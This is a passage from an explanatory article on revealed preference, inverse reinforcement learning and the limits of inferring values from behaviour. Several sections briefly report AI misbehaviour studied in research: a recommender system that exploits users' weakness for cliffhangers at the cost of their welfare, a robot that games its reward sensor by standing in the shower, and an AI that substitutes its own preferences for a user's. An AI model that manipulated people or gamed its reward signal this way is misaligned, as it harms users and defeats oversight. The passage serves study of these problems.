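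Sákovics finds it odd to call this behaviour rational, since the consumer gave up B when it became cheaper. He proposes replacing GARP with a stricter condition that holds λ constant across all the choices. He argues that the value of an extra unit of money depends on a person's lifetime wealth, which rarely changes much in a short time. The stricter condition tests a different theory, in which people weigh each purchase against keeping the money, rather than choosing the best bundle for a fixed budget.

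### Recovering indifference curves

In the 1948 paper, Samuelson wanted to construct a person's indifference curves from their purchases. The economist Ian Little had proved that this is possible for two goods, given enough well-chosen combinations of prices and quantities, and Samuelson offered another proof. From only a few purchases, an economist can find limits on where an indifference curve runs. Crawford and De Rock explain that the curve through any bundle must lie between the bundles the purchases show to be better and those they show to be worse.

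For example, the shopper's choices put limits on how many pears they would need with 3 apples to be exactly as well off as with (1, 4). On Tuesday they chose (1, 4) when (3, 0) cost the same, so (3, 0) is no better. Monday's purchase shows that (6, 2) is better than (1, 4). If the shopper's indifference curves bow towards the origin, mixtures of those two bundles are also better than (1, 4), including (3, 3.2), which lies two fifths of the way from (1, 4) to (6, 2). The shopper would therefore need between 0 and 3.2 pears, which means that, starting from (1, 4), two more apples are worth between 0.8 of a pear and 4 pears to them. This range is wide, and it holds only if the shopper is maximising.

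The utility function in the example gives a precise answer of 3 pears, but only because of the numbers chosen for it. Setting U₁ = 5 instead of 1 also satisfies the inequalities, and changes the function to the smaller of x + 2y − 5 and 2x + y − 6. The new function fits both purchases just as well but gives an answer of 1 pear.

The two functions also give different forecasts. Suppose that both fruits cost 1 on Wednesday and the shopper has 5 to spend. The best bundle is (1, 4) under the first function and (3, 2) under the second. GARP alone implies only that a shopper who spends the whole 5 will buy at least one apple. Whatever bundle the shopper buys for 5 on Wednesday is revealed preferred to (1, 4), which also costs 5. But if that bundle contained less than one apple, it would have been cheaper than (1, 4) on Tuesday, when the shopper chose (1, 4), so the two choices would violate GARP.

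If the shopper buys (3, 2) on Wednesday, the first function no longer fits. The purchase also shows that (3, 2) is at least as good as (1, 4), so the most pears the shopper could need with 3 apples falls from 3.2 to 2. More purchases at different prices would narrow the range further. Crawford and De Rock note that the limits eventually meet if the observations become completely dense, but no real record is nearly that dense.

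The constructed functions give less information about the MRS than they appear to, because each is made of flat pieces, and the MRS on every piece is the price ratio from one of the shopping trips. In this example, the MRS on a piece can only be one half or 2 pears per apple. Both functions give an MRS of one half at (6, 2) because the economist put Monday's price ratio into the formula. At (1, 4) they differ. The second function gives an MRS of 2, which was Tuesday's price ratio. The first has a corner there, so the shopper would need 2 pears to make up for losing an apple but would give only half a pear to gain one.

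An economist could add the assumption that the shopper's indifference curves are smooth. If the shopper is maximising, the MRS at each purchase containing both fruits must then equal the price ratio. Purchases can sometimes refute this assumption. Someone who buys the same bundle of both fruits at two different price ratios cannot be maximising a smooth utility function, because the MRS at that bundle cannot equal both ratios. Dziewulski and colleagues report that a smooth utility function fits the purchases if they satisfy the strong axiom and the shopper never buys the same bundle at different prices. The purchases of (6, 2) and (1, 4) meet both conditions. But utility functions whose indifference curves have corners also fit these purchases, so they do not show that this shopper's curves are smooth.

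### Measuring how far choices are from consistent

Purchases either pass or fail GARP, and a single inconsistency is enough to fail. In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (1990), Varian argued that economists may not want to reject maximisation when purchases come very close to passing. The most common measure of closeness is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), or consistency score, which Afriat proposed in 1972.

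To calculate the consistency score, the economist sets a stricter test for revealed preference. Bundle x_i counts as directly revealed preferred to x_j only if, at the prices on trip i, x_j would have cost at most a fraction e of the money spent on that trip, or p_i·x_j ≤ e(p_i·x_i). Lowering e removes comparisons in which the rejected bundle was only slightly cheaper. The score is the highest e between 0 and 1 at which no contradictions remain.

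For the purchases of (2, 4) and (4, 2), the shopper spent 10 each time and the other bundle would have cost 8. If e is 0.9, the reduced budget is 9 and each bundle is still strictly revealed preferred to the other. If e is 0.8, the reduced budget is 8, so the two strict comparisons become ties, which GARP permits. The consistency score is therefore 0.8. In the example with three fruits, the shopper spent 4 each time and the next bundle in the circle would have cost 3, so the score is 0.75.

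Varian interprets the gap between the score and 1 as the fraction of income the consumer wastes. If Tuesday's choice shows that (4, 2) is at least as good as (2, 4), then on Monday the shopper spent 10 when 8 would have made them just as well off, and wasted a fifth of the money. This interpretation assumes that the shopper has a stable ranking and follows it imperfectly. Someone whose tastes changed overnight could get the same score without wasting anything.

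Varian also pointed out that one number for the whole record gives little information about which purchases caused the inconsistency. A record of a hundred purchases scores 0.8 if this pair is its worst contradiction, and so does a record of the same pair repeated fifty times.

Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that purchases can score 1 and still violate GARP. The earlier shopper, who bought (10, 5) on Monday and (12, 1) on Tuesday, violated GARP, but the two bundles cost exactly the same on Tuesday. Lowering e even slightly below 1 removes Tuesday's comparison, so the score is 1.

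Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe the main alternatives. Varian's index adjusts each budget separately. The Houtman–Maks index is based on the largest consistent set of purchases. The money pump index is based on how much money a trader could extract by exploiting the contradictions, and the minimum cost index is based on the cheapest way to break every circle by ignoring some comparisons.

### What a passed test establishes

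Afriat's theorem shows that if a shopper's recorded purchases satisfy GARP, some increasing utility function fits them, and an economist can write down that function as proof. Passing the test is informative because some purchases fail it. No increasing utility function fits the choices of the shopper who bought (2, 4) and (4, 2), for example, so economists cannot describe every possible set of purchases as maximising one. How informative a pass is depends on the test's power, meaning how likely it was to catch someone who was not maximising.

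Passing the test does not identify a single utility function. The two functions that fit the purchases of (6, 2) and (1, 4) rank some other bundles differently. The first gives (2, 4) a utility of 1 and (6, 1) a utility of −1, while the second gives them utilities of 2 and 3, reversing their order. The two purchases therefore do not show which of these bundles the shopper prefers.

Passing the test also doesn't show that the person maximises, if that means comparing bundles and picking the best. A shopper who buys the same basket every week will always satisfy GARP, because all the observed bundles are identical and so none was ever cheaper than the one bought. Afriat's theorem then guarantees that some utility function fits the shopper's choices, even though the shopper may never have compared two baskets.

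Consistent mistakes can pass the test too. The careless shopper, who ranks bundles by xy, spent 60% of the money on apples when half would have been best. If the shopper does this on every trip, the purchases will satisfy GARP however long the record is, because someone maximising x³y² would buy exactly the same bundles. An economist who relied on that function would conclude that the shopper could not do better.

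## Inferring goals from behaviour by assuming that people act nearly optimally

Economists test whether some utility function fits a shopper's purchases. Computer scientists want to infer such a function from a person's behaviour so that a machine can help that person get what they want. They call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and most of their methods assume that people usually choose what is best for them.

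### The case for learning goals from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that bring more reward, a score that the programmer defines. The reward is easy to define for chess: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat other researchers' complaint that the method gives no guidance on what to reward when training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of driving, where a programmer would have to specify exactly how to trade one aim against another. They proposed learning the trade-offs from an expert driver instead.

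Records of behaviour are plentiful. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

A goal also carries over to new situations better than a habit does. If a road closes, someone who knows where a driver is going can look for another route, while someone who has only memorised the driver's turns is stuck. *Learning from humans*, in the online magazine The Gradient, quotes a description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In a 2018 experiment, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. A program that had learned to imitate the ant's walk failed completely, while one that had learned a reward function could use it to develop a new crawling gait.

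The quotation comes from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Their paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave the field its standard problem, which is to find a reward function for which the observed behaviour is optimal. They hoped to explain how people and animals learn, and to build machines that could do the same tasks. They began by describing all the reward functions that fit a given pattern of behaviour, so they knew from the start that there would be more than one.

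Russell later made learning from behaviour part of a plan for keeping machines under human control. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a fixed objective would try to stop anyone from interfering with it. He proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what these are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. In his model, a robot that is uncertain about a person's preferences never gains by preventing the person from switching it off. But the plan depends on how well behaviour reveals preferences. If many preferences fit what a person does, the robot will remain uncertain between them however long it watches.

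### States, actions, policies and rewards

IRL describes behaviour as a series of steps. At each step the person is in some state and takes an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state, and a reward function gives a number for each action in each state. The person wants the largest total reward, but later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

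For example, suppose a pensioner spends each hour either at home or in the park. They can stay where they are, or catch a bus that takes them to the other place by the next hour. They get a reward of 1 for each hour that starts in the park and 0 for each hour that starts at home, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

Staying in the park for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Catching the bus from home brings nothing this hour and leads to the park in the next, so it is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. Waiting at home for an hour and then catching the bus is worth only 8.1. In general, the value Q of taking action a in state s is:

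**Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γV(s′)**

Here R is the reward, s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the value of the best action there, averaged over the possible next states if there are several. In the park, waiting is worth 10 and catching the bus home is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9, or 9.1. A perfect optimiser therefore always catches the bus when at home and waits when in the park.

### Choosing better actions more often

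Real people are less regular, so most IRL methods assume that better actions are exponentially more likely:

**probability of action a in state s = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) ÷ the sum of exp(Q/σ) over all the actions available in s**

The number σ sets the amount of noise. At home, catching the bus is worth 0.9 more than waiting. If σ is 1, the pensioner catches it 71% of the time. If σ is 0.3, this rises to 95%, and if σ is 9, it falls to 52%.

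Economists call this formula the logit model, which Daniel McFadden developed in 1973. It is a special case of a rule the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, in which each option has a weight and a person chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. In the logit model, the weight is exp(Q/σ). John Rust extended the model in 1987 to decisions with later consequences, such as when to replace a bus engine. Economists call such models dynamic discrete choice models.

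Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that Rust's model and a standard version of IRL give the same choice probabilities, although they explain the randomness differently. In Rust's model, the pensioner always picks the best action, but which action is best depends partly on passing influences that the observer cannot see, such as a headache. In the IRL version, the pensioner gets a small bonus for varying their behaviour. Other researchers treat the less valuable choices as mistakes. An hour at home could therefore be an error or a sensible response to a headache, and the observer cannot tell which from how often it happens.

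The formula predicts some behaviour well. A model of this kind correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took on trips outside its training data. But a well-known flaw of Luce's rule is that the relative chances of two options never depend on what else is available. Suppose someone takes the bus and a taxi equally often, and the bus company then paints half its blue buses red. The rule treats red and blue buses as separate options with the same weight as the taxi, so it predicts that the person will take a taxi only a third of the time.

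An observer learns more from an imperfect chooser than from a perfect one, provided that the imperfections follow the formula. Rearranging the formula shows that the difference in value between two actions is σ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If σ is 1, someone who catches the bus 71% of the time must value it 0.9 above waiting. A perfect optimiser with the same values would always catch the bus, which would show that they prefer it but not by how much.

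### Different rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Even a perfect optimiser's behaviour fits many reward functions. A reward of zero for everything fits any policy, just as a constant utility function fits any purchases. Multiplying every reward by 3 also leaves the best actions unchanged. It does make a noisy chooser more likely to take the best action, but tripling σ as well cancels this out. The observer cannot tell whether the pensioner likes the park a little and chooses carefully, or likes it a lot and chooses carelessly. This is a mild case of the problem of not knowing how rational the person is.

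A less obvious change is to give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and add the following amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

**γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)**

Ng and colleagues described this in 1999 and called it reward shaping. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the total. The second step, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms containing Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later step. All that remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the person started, so the best policy stays the same.

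In the pensioner's case, let Φ be 0 at home and 10 in the park. The reward for catching the bus to the park becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, which is 9. The table compares this "ride reward" with the original "park reward".

| Action | Park reward | Value (Q) | Ride reward | Value (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, wait | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| At home, catch the bus | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| In the park, wait | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
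| In the park, catch the bus | 1 | 9.1 | −9 | −0.9 |

Someone with the park reward likes being in the park. Someone with the ride reward enjoys the ride there, dislikes the ride back and doesn't care where they are in between. If they are perfect optimisers, both always catch the bus at home and wait in the park. If they are noisy and σ is 1, both choose the better action 71% of the time in each place, because it is worth 0.9 more under either reward. According to Kang, shaping is the only ambiguity left in the noisy model once the observer knows σ, γ and how actions lead from one state to another.

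### When the environment changes

Now suppose that roadworks send the bus from home on a loop that ends back at home, and that a neighbour drives anyone who waits at home to the park. Buses from the park run as before. A perfect optimiser with the park reward waits for the neighbour, because waiting is worth 9 and riding the loop once first is worth only 8.1. Someone with the ride reward still gets 9 for catching the bus at home, so they ride the loop every hour, which is worth 90, and would even leave the park to do so.

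An observer who had learned the ride reward from a pensioner who likes the park would therefore make a bad prediction after the roadworks, even though that reward fitted the earlier behaviour perfectly. The prediction would fail because the 9 that the ride reward gives for catching the bus includes credit for arriving in the park. If the observer had recalculated the shaping term from where each journey now ends, the loop would earn nothing, the neighbour's lift would earn 9, and the prediction would be right. But the observer cannot tell from behaviour under the old timetable whether the pensioner likes catching the bus or reaching the park.

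Other ambiguities are harmless. Tripling all the rewards doesn't change a perfect optimiser's best policy in any environment. Neither does adding the same constant to every reward, unless people can end the process early, since a positive constant then gives them a reason to keep going. Even shaping is harmless if the only change to the environment is a payoff of known size. A park entry fee, for example, would reduce the original and shaped reward functions by the same amount in the same places, so both would still lead to the same behaviour.

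An ambiguity can also be harmless at first and become misleading when new options appear. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who moves from A to B may like B or may dislike A. If A and B are the only places, a reward of 1 for being in B differs only by a constant from a penalty of 1 for being in A. Once the person can also go to C, someone who likes B will prefer B to C, while someone who only dislikes A will be equally happy in B or C.

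### Narrowing the possible rewards

Observing people in new environments helps to narrow down the rewards they might be pursuing, just as observing purchases at new prices helps economists to narrow down a shopper's preferences. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who can set up any environment can learn as much about the reward as behaviour can reveal. Rawat and Rust describe a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them.

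The two bus timetables meet this condition. Suppose that σ is 1 and that some other reward function also fits the pensioner's behaviour under both timetables. It must differ from the true one by a shaping term calculated from the old timetable, and also by one calculated from the new timetable. Waiting in the park and catching the bus from there have the same results under both timetables, so both terms must use the same Φ. Waiting at home used to leave the pensioner at home but now takes them to the park, so 0.9Φ(home) must equal 0.9Φ(park). Φ is therefore the same in both places, and shaping only adds a constant. An observer who saw the pensioner's behaviour under both timetables could rule out the ride reward.

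Observing behaviour in two environments also makes it possible to refute the model. In a single environment, the model can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance, because the observer can use the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward, as Rawat and Rust note. For someone who catches the bus from home 71% of the time, this gives rewards of −0.34 for the bus and −1.24 for waiting, and no reason to look ahead. Purchases can violate GARP, but no record of such behaviour from one environment can refute the noisy model if rewards are unrestricted. With two timetables, the pensioner's behaviour supplies four probabilities, but the reward function has only three numbers that matter, ignoring the constant, so some sets of probabilities will fit no reward function.

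An observer who sees choices in only one environment has to add an assumption. Economists often assume that they know the payoff of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which the anchor action was giving up on the story, and the researchers set its payoff to zero. Kang calls this assumption a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor payoff can fit the data perfectly and still give wrong predictions.

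The pensioner's case supports Rawat and Rust. Setting the reward for waiting to zero in both places seems reasonable, but then only the ride reward fits the old timetable, even if the pensioner likes the park. Some IRL methods instead assume that rewards depend only on where a person is, not on what they do there. From the same behaviour, this assumption gives the park reward, up to a constant, which would be wrong if the pensioner enjoys the ride. The program that learned to make the damaged ant crawl relied on an assumption of this kind, and Kang argues that its method is guaranteed to recover the reward only under further conditions, including that the result of each action is certain.

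Rawat and Rust conclude that behaviour in one environment cannot identify a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together without further restrictions. Some predictions, such as the effect of the park entry fee, are still the same for every reward function that fits the behaviour, so economists can rely on them without determining which reward function is correct.

### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are unknown

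The argument from two timetables assumes that the observer knows what the pensioner believes about the buses. A pensioner who loved the park but had not heard about the roadworks would catch the bus from home and seem to enjoy the ride. Economists usually assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust describe as a strong assumption.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied an observer who knows an agent's goal but not its beliefs. They assumed that the agent has correct beliefs about the results of its decisions in the environment where the observer has seen it act, and calculated what the observer can predict about its decisions in other environments.

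The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B and tries to make as many patients as possible recover. The hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Among the current patients, 40% already have that level. All of them recover with B, and half recover with A. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond if the drug changed their blood pressure, so the AI could believe anything about them. It might expect A to cure all of them and B to cure none, so that A would cure 80% of all patients and B would cure 40%. Or it might expect the opposite, so that B would cure everyone and A would cure 20%. The observer therefore cannot rule out either choice.

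More experience of the new conditions would help. If the recovery rates were the same but more than two thirds of the current patients already had the fixed blood pressure, the AI would expect B to do better whatever it believed about the rest. Bellot and colleagues generalise this condition and prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. They also show that observing the agent in more environments can narrow the range of beliefs it might hold. But if the agent learns that its environment has changed without learning what changed, the observer can never rule out any decision.

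These limits apply even though the observer knows the goal. If the AI might be pursuing a goal with no known connection to recovery, its past behaviour gives no useful limits. Bellot and colleagues obtain some by assuming that the AI's own measure counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes. The AI might then rate B below A by as much as 64 percentage points, compared with 40 when the observer knows the goal. Inferring what a person wants is harder than either version of this problem if the observer is also unsure what the person believes.

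### An AI that chooses on someone's behalf

An AI that chooses for a person may follow that person's preferences, its own, or a mixture of the two. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models the AI as applying Luce's rule, using the person's weights with probability α and its own weights the rest of the time. In one example, the person chooses x, y and z with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while the AI chooses each of them a third of the time. When z is removed, the AI chooses x 7 times in 15, whereas an AI with only one set of weights would choose x and y equally often. From the size of this difference and the person's own choices, Suleymanov calculates that α is 1/2. Subtracting the person's share leaves probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for the AI's own choices, so it ranks the options in the opposite order. The calculation assumes that both sets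 of preferences follow Luce's rule exactly and that α is the same whatever the options are. The second assumption fails if the AI defers to the person more often when certain options are available. If the AI's choices always match the person's, the observer cannot tell whether it shares their preferences or merely follows them. If the observer sees only the AI's choices, they can recover at most two sets of weights, without knowing which belongs to the person.

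## The argument that behaviour cannot reveal values when rationality is unknown

An observer who uses the noisy-choice formula can work out how much a pensioner values the park, but only by assuming how the pensioner turns values into actions. Real people may not fit the formula. Rawat and Rust point out that people cannot be perfect optimisers if the program AlphaZero beats all of them at chess and Go, and that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of imperfect optimisers. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded that an observer who assumes nothing about how well a person pursues their values can learn nothing about those values from behaviour, even if the observer can predict everything the person would ever do.

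### Splitting a person into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function represents what the person wants. The planner is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so the person's policy is p(R), and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A perfect optimiser's planner returns the best policy for any reward function, while a forgetful or impulsive person's planner often returns a worse one.

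Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy and exactly how the environment works, so watching for longer would add nothing. This separates the problem from that of having too little data. They call a pair (p, R) compatible with the policy if p(R) equals the policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to work out which compatible pair is the person's own.

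For example, a pensioner always catches the bus to the park when at home, and always stays in the park once there. This behaviour fits a perfect optimiser who gets a reward of 1 for each hour in the park. It also fits someone who gets −1 for each hour in the park and whose planner always returns the worst possible policy.

### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward. The definition of a planner allows this because it doesn't require the output to depend on the reward.

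Knowing a person's whole policy therefore does not rule out any reward function. It rules out only the planners that would not produce that policy from any reward function.

Reward shaping is a milder problem. Assuming the noisy-choice formula, a second bus timetable was enough to rule out that the pensioner enjoyed the ride rather than the park. If the planner is unknown, new timetables do not help, because whatever the pensioner enjoys, some planner would produce the observed behaviour under every timetable.

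Assigning probabilities to rewards does not avoid the problem. To update those probabilities, the observer needs to know how likely the policy would be under each reward:

**P(π | R) = the sum, over all planners p, of P(π | R, p) × P(p)**

This has no value until the observer decides how probable each planner is, and the observer cannot work out those probabilities from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

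### Three degenerate explanations

Some compatible pairs are so uninformative that Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. They give three, and an observer can construct all of them from the policy alone. For the pensioner, they are:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the pensioner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing, and acts this way regardless |
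| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for catching the bus at home and for staying in the park, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for catching the bus at home and for staying in the park, 0 for anything else | Wants to do anything else, and always fails |

The pensioner never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs, but every action is a mistake under the anti-greedy pair. An assistant that tried to satisfy the reward in each pair would have no reason to do anything under the indifferent pair, would try to keep the pensioner's routine going under the greedy pair, and would try to disrupt it under the anti-greedy pair.

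The greedy pair is the least strange of the three, because companies often treat what people do as what they want. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated users who had both preferences and irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. They set the value of whatever else a user might have been doing to zero. When a recommendation system used information about both to get users to watch videos to the end, users did so about 77% of the time, but their average reward was about −2.4. When a system picked the videos users would most enjoy, they watched to the end only 46% of the time, but their average reward was about +3. Gorman and Armstrong could measure this harm only because they had decided in advance which of the users' traits were irrational.

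### How much a wrong guess could cost

An assistant that does not know the reward might still look for a safe course of action. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a limit on how safe such a course can be in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They studied robots whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a household robot that gets the maximum reading by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits the sensor. If any kind of error is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the shower reading is false or the readings everywhere else are. Armstrong and Mindermann applied the result to an assistant that knows a person's policy but not their reward.

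The result concerns regret, the difference between the most reward the assistant could have earned and what it did earn. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse:

1. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the reverse of R be 1 − R. Over t hours, any course of action earns totals under R and its reverse that add up to t.
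2. Let M be the most that anyone could earn under R, m the least, and G what the assistant earns. Its regret under R is M − G.
3. Under the reverse, the assistant earns t − G, and the most it could have earned is t − m. Its regret is therefore G − m.
4. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of M − m. This is also the largest regret that any course of action can have under R.
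5. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the result.

An assistant decides how the pensioner divides ten hours between the park and home. If the pensioner's reward is 1 for each hour in the park and 0 for each hour at home, spending seven hours in the park falls 3 short of the maximum reward of 10. If the rewards are reversed, it falls 7 short. Splitting the time evenly falls 5 short in either case, which is half the maximum.

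This is a worst-case bound, and it assumes that the reversed reward is possible. An assistant that was 95% sure the pensioner liked the park could leave them there for all ten hours with an expected loss of only 0.5, but behaviour alone cannot justify that 95%.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem belongs to a family of "no free lunch" theorems, which show that nobody can learn anything if every possibility counts equally. A preference for simplicity usually avoids this problem, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that it does not when we infer a person's values from their behaviour without knowing how rational they are.

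Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Suppose a program outputs the pensioner's true planner and reward. A few extra lines turn it into a program for the indifferent pair by applying the planner to the reward to get the policy, defining a planner that always returns this policy, and attaching a reward of zero. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs are about as easy to produce. If the extra lines add at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits more complex than the true pair. The same argument applies to every compatible pair, including the simplest, so the degenerate pairs are always within c bits of the minimum complexity.

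Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds little to the length of their description. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with each reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. Applying −p to −R then gives p(R), the original policy. So whatever the pensioner's true planner and reward are, another pair of nearly the same length fits the same behaviour but has exactly the opposite values.

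The proofs of both results assume a programming language in which these conversions are short. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stood for the pensioner's true pair and every other pair took millions of characters, and the simplest pair would then be the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring c to be "intuitively low enough", but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The requirement is modest for ordinary languages, in which a short loop can pick the largest of several numbers.

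Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that an account of a person that fits human judgements about rationality is longer than the degenerate pairs. Nobody has proved this, but they give several reasons for it. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of this and every other bias in every situation. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so any account includes information about whoever wrote it. And thousands of years of thought about human rationality have not produced a simple method for inferring values from behaviour.

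A sensible account would be complicated for these reasons, but so are the degenerate pairs, because each contains the whole policy. The shortest way to specify everything a person would do might be to write down their actual goals and ways of thinking, and compute their behaviour from these. In that case the sensible pair would be as short as the degenerate ones, or slightly shorter, and the conjecture would be false.

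The argument from reversal does not depend on the conjecture, but it does depend on how much small differences in code length matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, an explanation that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. Simplicity would then favour the true values if reversing them always meant adding a double negation, but a programmer can write the reversed pair directly. Code that picks the smallest of several numbers is as short as code that picks the largest, and a list of harms need not be longer than a list of benefits. Any small difference in length would reflect the programming language rather than the person.

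Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length penalises a greedy planner that consults the policy once for each available action, but a slightly longer planner can avoid this by detecting that the reward was built from a policy and running that policy once. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, and limiting only the planner's still allows the greedy pair. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes both, but allows mixtures that use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others.

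### A shopper who always chooses the worst

A shopper's purchases can satisfy the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) even if their values are the reverse of those the purchases suggest. A shopper with 20 to spend buys 10 apples and 5 pears when apples cost 1 and pears cost 2. When the prices swap and the shopper has 25, they buy 6.25 apples and 12.5 pears. These purchases satisfy GARP and match those of someone maximising u = xy, where x is the number of apples and y the number of pears.

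A second shopper might have values that follow −u. This shopper values an empty bag at 0 and (10, 5) at −50, less than any other bundle they could afford on the first day. If they always choose the affordable bundle they value least, they will buy the same fruit as the first shopper at every price and income, so no one could tell the two apart from their purchases.

If the numbers represent what each person wants, the difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to help. A friend with money to spare should buy the first shopper more fruit and the second none. If the numbers only summarised choices, the difference would be notational.

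Economists usually assume that people want more of every good. This rules out −u, since someone who minimised a function that rises with quantity would buy nothing. However, this is an assumption about what people want, and the purchases support it only if the shopper is competent. The assumption also leaves open which fruit the shopper prefers. Suppose someone values a pear as much as ten apples and spends all their money, but always on the worst bundle it can buy. On the first day they could buy 10 pears, but they buy 20 apples. On the second they could buy 25 pears, but they buy 12.5 apples. These purchases also satisfy GARP, because the shopper could not have afforded 20 apples on the second day. An economist who assumes that this shopper maximises will conclude that they like 20 apples at least as much as 10 pears, when they would much rather have the pears.

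### How this differs from testing a consumer

Like the economist, Armstrong and Mindermann's observer tries to infer preferences from choices, but starts with different information and asks a different question.

| | Testing a consumer with GARP | Inferring values with an unknown planner |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour the observer knows | A finite list of purchases | Everything the person would do in any situation |
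| Planner | Maximisation, which is the hypothesis under test | Any planner at all |
| Behaviour that would refute the account | Purchases that violate GARP | None |
| Effect of more observations | They can refute maximisation or narrow the possible preferences | None |

A shopper can fail the GARP test because the economist fixes in advance the planner, the rule that turns preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner vary, which makes any reward compatible with the behaviour, so their observer has no such test to run. Their observer also knows all of the behaviour from the start, so more data would not remove the uncertainty.

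### Ruling out absurd planners

To rule out planners that are indifferent to everything or always choose the worst option, an observer has to assume that people are at least somewhat competent. This assumption is natural, but predictive success cannot support it, because all compatible pairs make the same predictions about a person's behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that treating people as rational agents is a good way to predict what they will do, but *Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes predicting what people will do from finding out what they want in order to satisfy it.

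Even a modest assumption of this kind helps. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied people who are still learning what is best for them, such as someone trying different kinds of films. They assumed that the person's average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, eventually shrinks to zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the person by guessing each time that the person's previous action was the best one. The assumption rules out someone who always chooses the worst action, but it does not reveal how much better the best action is than the others. The researchers also proved that for any method of estimating the rewards themselves, there is a learner of this kind for whom the errors never shrink to zero. Their own method for estimating rewards relies on the stronger assumption that the person's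 choices come to follow the noisy formula with a known amount of noise.

Excluding absurd planners still leaves more than one ordinary planner to choose from. In *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, a shopper bids for chocolate in an auction where honest bids are best. The announcer first mentions either 60 or 0 at random, then calls the chocolate sweet if it is milk and sour if it is dark.

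| Number mentioned | Bid for "sweet" milk chocolate | Bid for "sour" dark chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

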